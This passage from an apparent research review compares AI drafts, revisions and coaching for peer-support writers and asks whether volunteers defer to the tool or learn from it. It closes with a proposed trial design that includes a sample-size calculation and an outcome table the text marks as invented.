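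The two training studies were short. Lend an Ear took about 20 minutes in all and CARE 75, and neither followed participants after the last conversation, so the gains might not have lasted until the next day.

CARE also shows that people can defer to a coach. One participant, who had been content with a reply until the AI offered a more polished one, feared becoming an "off the shelf counselor". Others resisted the AI's advice. One with experience of addiction cases rejected its suggestion to show more empathy to a simulated father who misused drugs, and said the concern should be for his family. Seeing more good alternative replies during practice predicted more empathy afterwards, so writers may learn from examples they see after attempting a reply themselves.

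### Does it help to keep the writer in charge?

Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, compared several kinds of writing help in one experiment, though the task was to argue with vaccine-sceptical posts. The 550 participants wrote alone, rewrote their own draft with AI, or had AI help from the start, through either an open chat box ("unguided") or four buttons, such as "Give me a hint" and "Make it clear" ("guided"). Participants then rated their own replies from 1 to 7.

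| Writer's rating | No AI | Rewriting | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 5.69 | 6.16 | 6.07 | 5.98 |
| Reflects my authentic thoughts | 6.35 | 6.18 | 6.24 | 5.91 |
| Sounds like me | 6.28 | 5.74 | 5.77 | 5.83 |

All three kinds of AI help made the replies seem more effective and less like the writer's own voice. Only unguided help significantly reduced the sense that a reply expressed the writer's thoughts. This fits the idea that people mind losing control of what they say more than losing control of how they say it, but the guided and unguided groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that buttons are better than a chat box. The reduction also appeared only for posts that argued from statistics, and no form of help had a significant effect on this sense for posts that told a personal story, which are closer to those on a support forum.

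Knowing that AI help was coming did not make the people who rewrote their own drafts put less effort into their first versions. These were as long, complex and informative as the replies of people who expected no help.

Bui and colleagues tested an even lighter kind of help. Their 401 participants wrote about things they were grateful for or wrote a letter of thanks, while an AI either suggested the next words or asked questions, such as how a friendship had enriched a hobby. The questions gave people a stronger sense that the text was theirs, though some participants didn't notice them. Among those who got suggestions, people who accepted more of them felt less ownership and control but liked the tool more. A platform that judged its drafting tool by user satisfaction could therefore end up encouraging people to rely on suggestions, when it ought to worry about that habit.

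### Comparing drafts, revisions and coaching

No study has compared all three kinds of help by randomly assigning peer supporters to them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and only the coaching studies tested how people wrote afterwards without the AI.

| Study | Help | Evidence on deference | Wrote unaided afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAILEY trial | Revisions | Suggestions accepted | No |
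| Singapore study | Short drafts | Suggestions used, and how far people changed them | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Drafts and revisions | Interviews | No |
| Kuhr and Stavrova | Drafts | None, as the researchers assigned the copying | Yes, but not as a test of learning |
| Li, Bae and colleagues | Drafts and revisions | Writers' sense of authenticity | No |
| Bui and colleagues | Suggested words or questions | Suggestions accepted and sense of control | No |
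| Kumar and colleagues | Coaching | Phrases copied and similarity between writers | Yes, minutes later |
| Louie and colleagues | Coaching | Interviews about accepting or rejecting advice | Yes, minutes later |

Coaching comes out best because it is the only kind of help known to improve later replies, even if only for a few minutes. AI drafts are the riskiest. Copying them is associated with less compassion, and in other tasks, people who took finished answers did worst when working alone. Revisions probably fall in between. The supporter has to attempt a reply herself, which seems to protect her sense of ownership and her effort, but nobody has shown that she learns from revisions. Adding a sentence to each suggestion explaining why it might help would be a simple improvement.

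A platform also has to consider who will use each kind of help. A volunteer with ten minutes to spare may press a draft button but never open a training course, so training, the safest kind of help, could reach the fewest people.

### Saved effort or loyalty to a teammate?

Saved effort explains more of these results than a social response does. Liu's participants skipped more problems after a machine had been giving them answers, and nothing about the machine suggested a teammate. Shastry and Gray attribute their own findings to people sparing themselves emotional labour. PeerPen's users appreciated a draft when it was close to what they meant and resented it when fixing it took longer than starting again.

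Saved effort does not fully explain why people follow suggestions, however. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, suggestions changed what people wrote without reliably reducing their workload or the time they took, although the study was small. A third explanation is that people may have thought the suggestions were better than their own wording, which is often a sensible reason for a beginner to accept a draft.

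The social explanation has hardly been tested. The main evidence for it is still the desert survival experiment, in which students conformed more to a computer when they were evaluated together with it. None of the newer studies varied whether the writing tool seemed like a partner, so they don't rule out that Ana would defer more to a tool that seemed like one.

### The missing trial

To settle whether supporters defer to drafts or learn from them, a trial would need to take the tool away after weeks of use. Volunteers would first answer ten archived posts unaided. Researchers would then randomly assign them to eight weeks on the platform with AI drafts, AI revisions, AI coaching or no AI. Afterwards, the volunteers would answer ten new archived posts unaided, and ten more a month later.

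The table shows invented average scores on the six-point TalkLife scale for four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Before | With the tool | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Learned from the tool | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Relied on it but lost nothing | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Relied on it and lost skill | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The existing trials of drafts and revisions cannot distinguish the three outcomes, because they collected data only while the tool was switched on, when all three look the same.

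The trial need not be enormous. To detect a difference of *d* between two groups four times out of five, a researcher needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each. For a difference of 0.2, slightly less than HAILEY's effect, that is 400. Averaging ten replies from each person removes much of the noise. If one person's replies correlate at 0.3, the number falls to

16 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) / (10 × 0.2²) = 148.

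Four groups would need about 600 volunteers, so the researchers would have to recruit 800 if a quarter dropped out. They should try to test the dropouts too, because people who depended on the tool might be the first to leave when it was removed.

People who have sought support themselves, rather than software that rates empathy by the same criteria as the tool, should judge the replies without knowing who wrote them. The researchers should also measure how similar the volunteers' replies have become and ask the volunteers how much they cared about each person. During the eight weeks, the researchers could include flawed drafts with a few practice posts, but these drafts must not go to real seekers.

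The trial should measure the quality of replies and also keep counting how many real posts each volunteer answers after losing the tool. Liu's participants gave up more often after their help was removed, and a volunteer can give up by scrolling past a post. If volunteers who had used drafts wrote as well as before but answered half as many people, a test using only archived posts would not detect the harm.
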